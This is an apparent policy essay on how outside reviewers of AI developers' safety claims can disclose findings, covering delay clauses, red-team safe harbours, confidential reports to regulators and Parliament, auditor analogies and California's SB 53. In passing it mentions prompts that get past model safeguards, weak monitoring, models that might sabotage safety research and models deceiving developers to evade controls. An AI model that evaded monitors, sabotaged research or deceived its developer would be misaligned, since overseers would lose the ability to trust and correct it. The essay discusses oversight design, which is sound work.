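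The contract gave the company a veto over publication, and it took publicity and a regulator to reduce that veto to a delay. The company could also publish during those two years, so doctors could read its interpretation of the data but not Dong's. An AI developer with a veto, or an open-ended right to delay, has the same advantage, because it can keep citing its risk report while the reviewer waits to publish.

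Such clauses later became unusual at American medical schools. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) surveyed administrators at 107 of these schools for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*. More than 85% said their office would refuse a contract that let the sponsor decide whether to publish the results. Medical schools have bargaining power that AI reviewers lack, because a drug company needs the schools' patients and doctors and would meet the same refusal at most other schools.

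### Coordinated disclosure and safe harbours for AI

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model often has nowhere obvious to report it. Many developers run programmes for reporting conventional security bugs, but these may not cover a model that gives dangerous advice. The same flaw may affect several companies' models, since a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose adapting coordinated disclosure to these problems. Their plan has three parts:

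- Researchers would file standardised reports that identify the model version, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it, and would follow agreed rules of good conduct.
- Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, and promise not to punish people who follow the rules.
- A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models may have the flaw.

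The promise not to punish anyone is called a safe harbour. It matters most to researchers who have signed nothing except a product's terms of service. They have no duty to the developer to keep their findings confidential, but the terms may forbid the tests themselves, for example by banning attempts to get round a safeguard. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research. Under a technical one, it promises not to suspend the researcher's account for such research. A researcher who loses her account halfway through a study may be unable to finish it, even if nobody threatens to sue.

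Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. Of the seven companies examined in the 2024 paper, several, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, offered some legal protection for security research. After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its protection to cover some research on model safety. Protection for accounts was much rarer. None of the large developers appears to have adopted the full 2025 plan, and a coordination centre would need several of them to join.

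Neither proposal would help a commissioned or embedded reviewer much. A promise not to sue people who break the terms of service doesn't release anyone from a nondisclosure agreement. Critics who work only from a published system card don't need a safe harbour to point out a weak inference, because they have not tested anything. They may choose whether to give the developer a few days to reply.

### Where the comparison with software fails

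Delaying disclosure of a software bug makes sense because secrecy protects users while the maker prepares a patch. But when a safety claim is overstated, people are already relying on it, and delay keeps them from learning that they shouldn't.

Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocks 94% of requests for help with weapons, and a reviewer finds that the test set was far too easy. A hospital, an insurer and a government department are deciding this month whether to use the model. If the reviewer waits 90 days to publish, all three will decide using the wrong figure. The developer doesn't need the 90 days, because it could add a warning to the report in an afternoon.

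Waiting does not guarantee a correction either. METR sent Anthropic its first list of objections to the February 2026 risk report 44 days before publishing them, which is almost exactly CERT/CC's waiting period. On the day METR published, it was still expecting Anthropic to correct the public version of the report.

Public debate continues while a correction is pending. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research twofold, and METR's criticism of the wording did not appear until November. In September, as Brinsa notes, Anthropic's chief executive named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. People were therefore debating this subject when they could read only the more confident wording. No delay clause caused the gap, since METR was still doing its work, but one would have prolonged it.

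The strongest reason to delay criticism of a claim is that the reviewer may be wrong. A false accusation can do real damage, and the developer may have a good answer, as Anthropic did to an objection that METR dropped in its March 2026 review. But checking a factual point takes days, and METR's one-week notice allows time for that. If the developer wants to run a new experiment in its defence, it can publish the result later.

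Reviewers also find real weaknesses in safeguards, and the comparison with software holds for these. Constantin lists four areas that OpenAI wants outsiders to examine. In one, the safety case, assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the stated conditions. In another, they would try to break the safeguards. A finding about how to break a safeguard may justify a delay because attackers can use it as instructions, but a finding about the safety case usually doesn't justify one.

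A single finding can both disprove a developer's claim and help attackers. For example, a reviewer might discover a phrasing that always gets past the developer's filter. She could immediately publish that the claim is false and withhold the phrasing until the developer has blocked it. A clause that delays the whole review would prevent her from doing this.

### A workable clause

A clause based on these practices might read as follows (the wording is invented):

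The developer may ask once, within seven days of receiving the draft, to delay specified passages by up to 30 days. It must state in writing which weakness it is repairing and why publishing the passages would make that weakness easier to exploit. The reviewer may publish everything else after the seven days, and the delayed passages when the delay ends, without further approval.

Thirty days is a compromise. Retraining a model may take longer than patching a program, so some developers will want the 90 days that Project Zero allows. But a developer can often limit the danger sooner, for example by blocking certain requests or switching off a feature. Whatever the length of the delay, the clause should state that a revised draft does not restart it.

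The grounds for a delay matter as much as the limit on it. Under Apollo Research's agreement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The same rule would suit delays, and would be easier to enforce for them, because the developer has to name a repair and the reviewer can later check whether the developer made it. Needing time to prepare a response would not justify a delay, nor would an approaching product launch or share sale.

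The clause also needs an exception for imminent danger. If a reviewer reasonably believes that people will be seriously hurt before the 30 days end, she should be able to warn them at once. She can tell users what to avoid without explaining the attack. This judgement has to be the reviewer's, because a developer that disagreed about the danger could otherwise block the warning. Requiring her to give the developer a day's notice, where there is time, would catch some false alarms.

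Finally, the reviewer should be free to announce that it is delaying publication of a finding. Project Zero has done something similar since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a bug, it publishes the maker's name, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. An AI reviewer could write: "On 3 March we sent the developer a finding about its February risk report. We will publish it by 2 April." Attackers would learn very little from this, and readers would know to treat the risk report with some caution until the finding is published.

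Apollo Research could probably publish such a note already, because OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Transluce plans to describe its conditions in its final report, so if OpenAI delayed that report, the description could not alert anyone to the delay until the report came out.

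## Confidential reports to regulators and parliaments

Some findings should stay out of public reports however long the reviewer waits. In 2026 SecureBio reviewed the discussion of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February risk report. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions in two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. But suppose it had got instructions for a weapon out of the model, and Anthropic had replied that they would not work. SecureBio could not responsibly publish the instructions, and without them readers would have only the two organisations' conflicting claims. Government scientists could probably settle the disagreement if somebody showed them the evidence.

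Officials may also need secrets that are less dangerous. When METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, it saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They showed worrying behaviour by Anthropic's models and how the monitors had responded. According to 春夏冬, these examples persuaded METR that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the missing items. Its review warned the public about the monitoring, but an official who wanted to know how weak it was would need the examples.

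Confidential escalation means passing confidential material to a public body without publishing it. For this to work, a contract clause or statute must lift the reviewer's duty of confidence, and the public body must have the power to receive the material, keep it secret and act on it.

### No published agreement has an escalation clause

A suitable clause could be short (the wording is invented):

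The reviewer may give any finding, with the evidence for it, to the public bodies listed in the schedule if it reasonably believes the finding is relevant to their work. The reviewer does not need the developer's consent, and the developer may not end the review because of such a report.

No evaluator agreement made public so far appears to let reviewers report confidentially to regulators or parliaments. Developers have mostly published excerpts and summaries, so a full contract could include such a clause, but a reviewer who had won this right would have strong reason to mention it.

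Some existing terms come fairly close to allowing confidential reports to regulators or parliaments. But OpenAI's exception for disclosures required by law doesn't cover voluntary reports, and the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear Transluce's complete findings, is not a public body. METR may publicly describe Anthropic's redactions and say whether they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into a category it may redact. If METR disagrees, it can complain in public, but nobody outside the two organizations can read the passage and decide who is right.

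Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can report incidents but doesn't specify to whom. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for how they should report their findings.

METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, and it belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. But Anthropic's terms separate the embedded team from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. A METR employee who advises European officials should therefore know nothing about what the team has seen, and so could not report it.

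Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure about a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and an agreement with her employer cannot take that right away. For some matters, she may make the disclosure to an MP. But the Act overrides only a worker's agreements with her employer. The nondisclosure agreement between the reviewing organisation and the developer would stay in force, so the organisation still could not hand over the evidence.

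### Who could receive the evidence in Britain

The AI Security Institute has specialists who could understand a technical finding. It could also keep one confidential reasonably well, because the Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for information received in confidence and for commercial interests. But the institute relies on developers' cooperation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing.

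The government describes the relationship more warmly. In the parliamentary question and answer *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the minister Chris Elmore wrote on 3 December that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Both accounts may be true, since a developer can cooperate on most models and withhold one. A reviewer who took a finding to the institute would reach people who could judge it but could not order the developer to change anything.

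### The Commons committee and the METR report

The clearest test so far began with a request from Parliament rather than a reviewer's report. Liam Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. On 27 November 2026 he wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, about METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The committee had been running an inquiry into AI since 30 September and had already questioned senior staff from Anthropic and three other developers.

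According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Byrne asked Anthropic to provide the complete report, or access to the missing material in some other form, and to explain the basis for each redaction. Byrne gave the company until 4 December.

On the last day, White replied to Byrne that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the full report or the omitted information. She repeated the reason Anthropic had given METR for redacting it, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

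The reply gave one reason for all the redactions. If Faisal's account of the first letter is right, Byrne had asked for more than that. Anthropic could have described each redaction without revealing any figures, for example by stating that one passage concerned training methods and another a forecast for a future model. The committee could then have asked why a forecast needed as much protection as a training method.

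Byrne replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He took White's argument as an objection to publication, and said that a good reason to withhold material from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument, at least in principle. Anthropic says it worries that rivals would learn how to go faster, but they would learn nothing from a document that stayed with the committee. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't trust the committee to keep the document secret, or that the MPs could do little with it. White made neither argument in her letter, perhaps because the first request had not been for a confidential copy. Anthropic had a week to answer the second request.

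### What a select committee can do to a company

Commons select committees can "send for persons, papers and records". They normally start with a polite letter, as Byrne did. If that fails, the committee can make a formal order. If the recipient disobeys, the committee can report the matter to the House of Commons, which may find the recipient in contempt.

The House of Commons has only weak punishments for people who ignore a summons. It has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since the nineteenth century. In practice it can admonish people, which mainly hurts those who care about their reputation in Britain. The Commons Committee of Privileges recommended in 2022 that Parliament make it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse, but Parliament does not appear to have done so. In the US, defying a valid subpoena from Congress is a federal crime.

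A committee also can't enforce an order abroad, and Anthropic and METR are both American. The committee could summon White, who works in Britain, but she may not have the report.

A committee has more leverage when the person holding the documents comes to London. In November 2018 the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a small software company, Six4Three, had obtained in a lawsuit. A Californian court had sealed them. When Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, visited London on business, the committee sent an officer of the House to his hotel with an order to hand them over, and he eventually did. The committee published about 250 pages of them on 5 December.

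A METR employee who travelled to London with the unredacted report could face the same demand. A formal order may help a reviewer who wants to cooperate but whose contract forbids voluntary disclosure, because contracts often allow disclosures that the law requires. Parliamentary privilege would prevent British courts from holding the reviewer liable for evidence given to the committee. A Californian court might take a different view of the contract, so a reviewer would need legal advice in both countries before relying on these protections.

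The Facebook case also helps explain why a developer might hesitate to send a committee anything. Committees can take evidence in private, and leaking it is a contempt of Parliament, but the committee may later decide to publish it. Byrne's offer of confidentiality is a promise by the committee, and Anthropic would have little recourse in court if MPs changed their minds.

### Bank auditors have to report

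Banking law doesn't leave any of this to a promise or a polite letter. A bank's outside auditor sees confidential records under a contract with the bank, much as METR sees Anthropic's. But under Article 63 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive (2013/36/EU), auditors must promptly tell the bank's supervisor about any fact or decision they come across in their work that is liable to do one of the following:

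- amount to a material breach of the rules that govern banks
- affect the bank's ability to keep operating
- lead the auditor to refuse to certify the accounts, or to express reservations about them

An auditor who reports in good faith does not breach any contractual or legal restriction on disclosure or incur any liability. The auditor must inform the bank's management at the same time, unless there are compelling reasons not to. Article 12 of the EU's Audit Regulation (537/2014) places a similar duty on auditors of other "public-interest entities", such as insurers.

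In Britain, section 342 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets an auditor give a financial regulator information or an opinion without breaching any duty, whether or not the regulator asked for it. The auditor must act in good faith and reasonably believe that the material is relevant to the regulator's functions. Regulations made in 2001 require auditors to report in more serious cases, for instance if they reasonably believe that a firm may have broken a requirement in a way that could be of material significance to the regulator.

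The Banking Act 1987 protected British auditors who chose to report to the Bank of England, but did not require them to. In 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden enormous losses through fraud. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the British inquiry, recommended making it a duty for auditors to report, and Britain and the EU both did so within a few years.

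Whether reporting is a right or a duty would matter to a reviewer like METR, which has admitted that its need for good relations with developers affected some of its choices. If an evaluator has only a right to report, the developer may hold a report against it when the contract comes up for renewal, because the evaluator chose to make it. An evaluator with a duty to report can truthfully say that it had no choice, and the developer would gain little by switching because any replacement would have the same duty.

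Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act gives a company the chance to report itself before its auditor does. An auditor who finds a likely illegal act first tells management. If the act materially affects the accounts and management does not correct it, the auditor may have to report formally to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send its report to the Commission within another business day, even if it also resigns. This last step creates most of the pressure, because a board has little reason to stay silent if it knows the Commission will find out anyway.

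A reporting duty for AI reviewers would need different triggers from the ones for banks, which would miss some of the most useful findings. METR agreed with Anthropic in its October review that the overall risk was low, so a rule that applied when a reviewer refused to endorse the report would not have covered the weak monitoring. A better trigger might be private evidence that would give a reasonable reader a materially different view of the risk than the public version does. This would cover the monitoring examples, and perhaps also Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2".

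### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners rather than auditors. Supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows far more about its own risks than outsiders do. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic says this lets a third party notice when a bank's risk-taking could threaten the public.

The comparison is fair as a description of where the evaluators sit and what they see. METR's team has roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The legal position is quite different:

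| | Resident bank examiner (US) | A bank's auditor (EU and UK) | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | The state | A private firm that the bank pays | A nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies |
| Gets in because | The law requires it | The law requires an audit | Anthropic invited the team |
| May publish | Almost nothing about an individual bank | An opinion on the accounts | Conclusions and evidence, apart from redactions |
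| Can tell the supervisor | Everything | Certain findings, as a duty | Nothing confidential, under any published term |
| If the company ignores a finding | The supervisor can give orders and impose fines | The supervisor can do the same | METR can criticise the company in public |

Bank examiners can see kinds of information that Anthropic doesn't share with METR. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and could leak something by accident, though it can approve an exception if the architecture is highly relevant to a risk. Bank examiners work with other companies too, but an American bank can't refuse to show them customer accounts for that reason. A federal statute (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)) lets a bank show its supervisor privileged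 documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. AI developers would be more willing to share legal advice about an incident if they had similar protection.

METR has an important advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its findings. Examiners' findings are confidential, and the public may learn of them only after a disaster. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve. The examiners had direct access to a regulator with strong powers, but the regulator did not use those powers in time, and most depositors did not know about the warnings. If a developer tells its critics that the government has seen everything, that does not show that anyone in government has acted.

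The bank's auditor may therefore be the more useful model. METR could keep its independence and right to publish, and could report whatever it didn't publish to a supervisor. Someone would first have to create that supervisor or give an existing body the power to act.

Payment by the developer is a smaller obstacle to reporting than it seems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Banks pay their auditors too, and American national banks pay for their own examinations through compulsory fees. But Accenture has no legal duty to report a paying client to the authorities, so a consultancy that did so would be risking its business for reasons of conscience alone.

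### What the White House Accord settles

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

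The pledge provides for auditors but doesn't settle whom they may tell. Neither Anthropic's summary of the pledge nor the reported deadlines mention a duty, or even permission, to report to the government. A company could apparently meet the December deadline with an auditor who reports only to its own executives. The word "auditor" may mislead people because it suggests the legal duties of financial auditors, which a voluntary pledge can't create. Nor can such a pledge override a nondisclosure agreement.

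Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they will write the contracts without knowing what the standards require. An auditor signing in December could ask for a clause letting any later government standard on reporting override the duty of confidence. The January standards may cover only what companies do internally, in which case the clause would have no effect, but it would not harm the developer.

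### The case against escalation

A confidential report is more likely to leak when more organisations hold it. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the risk is 2% with one holder and nearly 10% with five. Attackers already target reviewers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) discloses that attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A parliamentary committee, which normally deals with policy papers, would probably be easier to break into.

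Officials don't always need a copy, though. They could read the report on a developer's premises, on a computer without an internet connection, and leave with only their notes. The Commons committee was apparently open to this, since it first asked for the missing material in any form. A reviewer can also limit what it passes on. An official assessing Anthropic's monitors needs examples of what the monitors missed, which would do little to help a rival train a better model. METR's report on the pace of research is much harder to trim, because its evidence consists of training details.

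Developers might respond to escalation by granting less access. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. An engineer who would admit to a reviewer that a monitor had been off for a week may also say nothing if the remark could reach a regulator. Companies might also look less hard for problems. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary of a METR post, lists this among the drawbacks METR sees in asking developers to disclose more. METR nonetheless proposed tiers of disclosure, with some information going only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

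This objection is serious when an escalation clause appears in only one company's contract, because that company takes a risk its competitors avoid. It is weaker against a law that covers every large developer. A bank can't avoid its auditor's reporting duty by going without an auditor. Bank employees may still choose their words more carefully around auditors, and AI engineers probably would too, but a regulator with its own power to demand records would depend less on their frankness.

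The last objection is that officials may not understand what they receive. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still found that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. An MP, who has far less time, will not do better. Worse, an official might mistake a disagreement between experts for proof of wrongdoing, or accept the developer's confident reassurance because it is easier to follow.

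Public bodies can get help with this. Commons committees can appoint specialist advisers. British financial regulators can obtain an outside expert's report on a firm, at the firm's expense, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. In AI, though, many people qualified to advise have worked for a developer, hope to, or have friends who do. The AI Security Institute has its own researchers, but it is part of a government that wants good relations with the same companies. For the METR report, Byrne's committee could appoint two or three advisers with no current ties to Anthropic or its competitors, let them read the full text, and ask them where METR might have misread the evidence.

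## California's SB 53 and the reviewers it leaves out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, lets a frontier AI developer's employees report serious dangers and misleading safety claims to the authorities, but it does not give outside reviewers the same right. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The employees' right is similar to that of a bank's auditor, who can by statute report to the banking supervisor regardless of the auditor's contract with the bank.

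### Which companies and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Large developers have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

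Outsiders can't easily tell which companies have passed the computing threshold. OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Anthropic has published a framework for complying with the act, so it evidently expects to be covered.

Much of the act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than one billion dollars of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

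- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could easily have found elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI points out two less obvious gaps. Hundreds of deaths in separate small accidents would not count, because no single incident would reach the threshold. A huge cyberattack would not count either if a person directed the model to carry it out.

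### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53's ban on false statements is its most important rule for a reviewer who has found an overstated claim. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented and followed its own framework.

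The ban covers more than the documents the act requires. As written, it could apply to a blog post, an interview, or even a developer's private answer to a reviewer's question, though no court appears to have ruled on this. The ban also covers true statements that mislead. Suppose a developer writes that its model refused all 200 test requests for help with nerve agents, but leaves out that staff had first removed 30 requests that the model answered. The statement is accurate, but most readers would wrongly conclude that the model had refused every request it was given.

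The act doesn't define "materially". In American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court might adapt that test. An error of a tenth of a point in a benchmark score would not be material under that test.

The ban also exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely says that a monitor covers every AI agent in the company but never asked anyone, the statement is honest but probably not reasonable. But a developer that reads too much into a small survey can often argue that competent people interpret such evidence differently. Many of the overstatements that reviewers find would therefore probably be lawful.

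Large developers face a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Smaller frontier developers don't face this penalty, but they still break the law if they lie about catastrophic risk, so their employees can report it.

### Redactions in published documents

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to comply with the act, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

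These rules would have helped with some of the problems in earlier reviews. A developer could not delete a paragraph without telling readers, and the Attorney General could later ask for the original. But the rules don't apply to cuts a developer makes in someone else's review. Anthropic used a contractual right to remove most of the strongest evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research pace, and SB 53 did not require it to justify each cut.

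The ban on misleading statements still applies when a developer lawfully redacts evidence that a risk is higher than the public text suggests. Outsiders will seldom be able to detect a breach, because the evidence of it is redacted.

### Who may report, and to whom

SB 53 added sections 1107 and 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. They work alongside section 1102.5, an older whistleblower law that covers every industry.

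| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | "Covered employees" of a frontier developer | Employees generally |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of the law, including SB 53 |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry |
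| What they must believe | They need reasonable cause to believe that the information shows the danger or breach | They need reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach |

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes injury, death or loss of property; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes injury or death; and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a court could read "responsible" broadly, to include anyone working on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of the safety team.

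This list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. A member of the safety team can warn about a catastrophic danger before any harm happens, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof that harm will happen. The list has confused some critics, including the San Francisco Public Press, which reported in a December 2025 investigation that employees mostly have protection only after somebody has been hurt.

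The critics are right that the threshold will discourage people from reporting. An engineer who thinks a model might help someone make a toxin has no good way to tell whether the toxin would hurt 30 people or 300. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts the threshold with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant danger to even one person.

The list of recipients is unclear in two places. Nobody has defined "federal authority", and the term may not cover members of Congress. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that "Attorney General" could mean California's or the federal one. The second ambiguity probably makes little difference, because the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway.

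Neither list includes journalists, the general public or outside reviewers, even in an emergency. If an Anthropic employee tells METR's embedded team that a number in a risk report is wrong, neither section protects that conversation, so she is relying on the company's encouragement to talk to METR.

A frontier developer may not make or enforce any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Her nondisclosure agreement is therefore no obstacle to telling the Attorney General about a breach of SB 53, even if the proof is confidential. Other employees are on weaker ground when the proof is a trade secret. Section 1102.5 exempts actions that employers take against employees who violate trade-secret confidentiality, and section 1107.1 has no such exemption. (A federal law gives some immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials.)

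### The anonymous channel

A large developer must also give covered employees a way to report problems anonymously inside the company. Each month, it must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

The monthly updates give an employee a record of how long the company has known about a problem. If she reports a misleading statement in March and by June has received three messages saying it is still under review, she can take the matter to the Attorney General and show the messages.

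An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI found that an employee who honestly reports a danger on thin evidence may therefore have no claim for retaliation under section 1107.1 if the company works out who she is and dismisses her, even though she used the channel correctly. In a safety team of 20, a detailed report may point to one or two people, and the act does not explicitly forbid the company to try to identify the reporter.

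Covered employees can also call the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General runs for all industries. Officials must keep the caller's identity and information confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Covered employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

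### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report.

Suppose a researcher reports a false statement on 3 March and loses her job on 20 March. The timing and a few emails may be enough to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The developer might win if it can produce a list from February of planned redundancies that names her, but it will probably lose if it can offer only a manager's recollection that her work had been getting worse.

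The court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order. The judge deciding whether to issue the order must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak. An employee who wins may recover her lawyers' fees.

Lawyers disagree about how much money a covered employee could get. Luskin complains that the act does not spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, advises employers that covered employees may sue for damages. Greenberg Traurig is probably right, because the act leaves other remedies under state law in place, but an employee may have to litigate the point.

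The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten and a half minutes.

### How contractors dropped out of the bill

The San Francisco Public Press reported that the expert group Newsom convened before SB 53 recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. The bill still covered contractors on 2 September 2025, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but no longer did three days later. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. It also lists the good-faith exception, a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the removal of a requirement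 for independent audits from 2030.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes. His office declined to name the people involved.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi argued that if too many people had whistleblower protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had reasonable concerns about trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI sees another advantage in limiting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees, who should know enough to make informed reports.

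Neither argument is a good reason to leave out embedded evaluators. METR has six people inside Anthropic, so protecting them would barely increase the number of possible whistleblowers. They are also at least as well placed as most covered employees to recognise a serious risk. They could report to the Attorney General in confidence, so competitors would not see the trade secrets in their reports.

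Wiener called the act a "very bold new step" because it protects reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. The San Francisco Public Press pointed out that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways already do this, and cover contractors too. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, backed an early draft but were disappointed by the final one. Luskin criticised the exclusion of external auditors.

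Some opponents thought even the earlier version went too far. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that whistleblowers could interpret it subjectively, which could harm responsible developers.

### Could an embedded evaluator count as an employee?

A worker whose agreement calls her a "contractor" may still be an employee. California's Labor Code generally presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee of whoever hired her. To rebut this, the hiring company must prove that it does not control how she works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent trade. The code has many exceptions, and courts sometimes use an older test that depends mainly on control. One worker can have two employers at once.

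Individual contractors who work full-time for one developer under long contracts have the best chance of protection under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI thinks they could argue that they are employees, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* makes a similar point about some contractors. An obvious candidate is a tester who has spent 18 months attacking one company's models, takes instructions from its managers and has no other clients. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their contractors' practices because California defines "employee" broadly.

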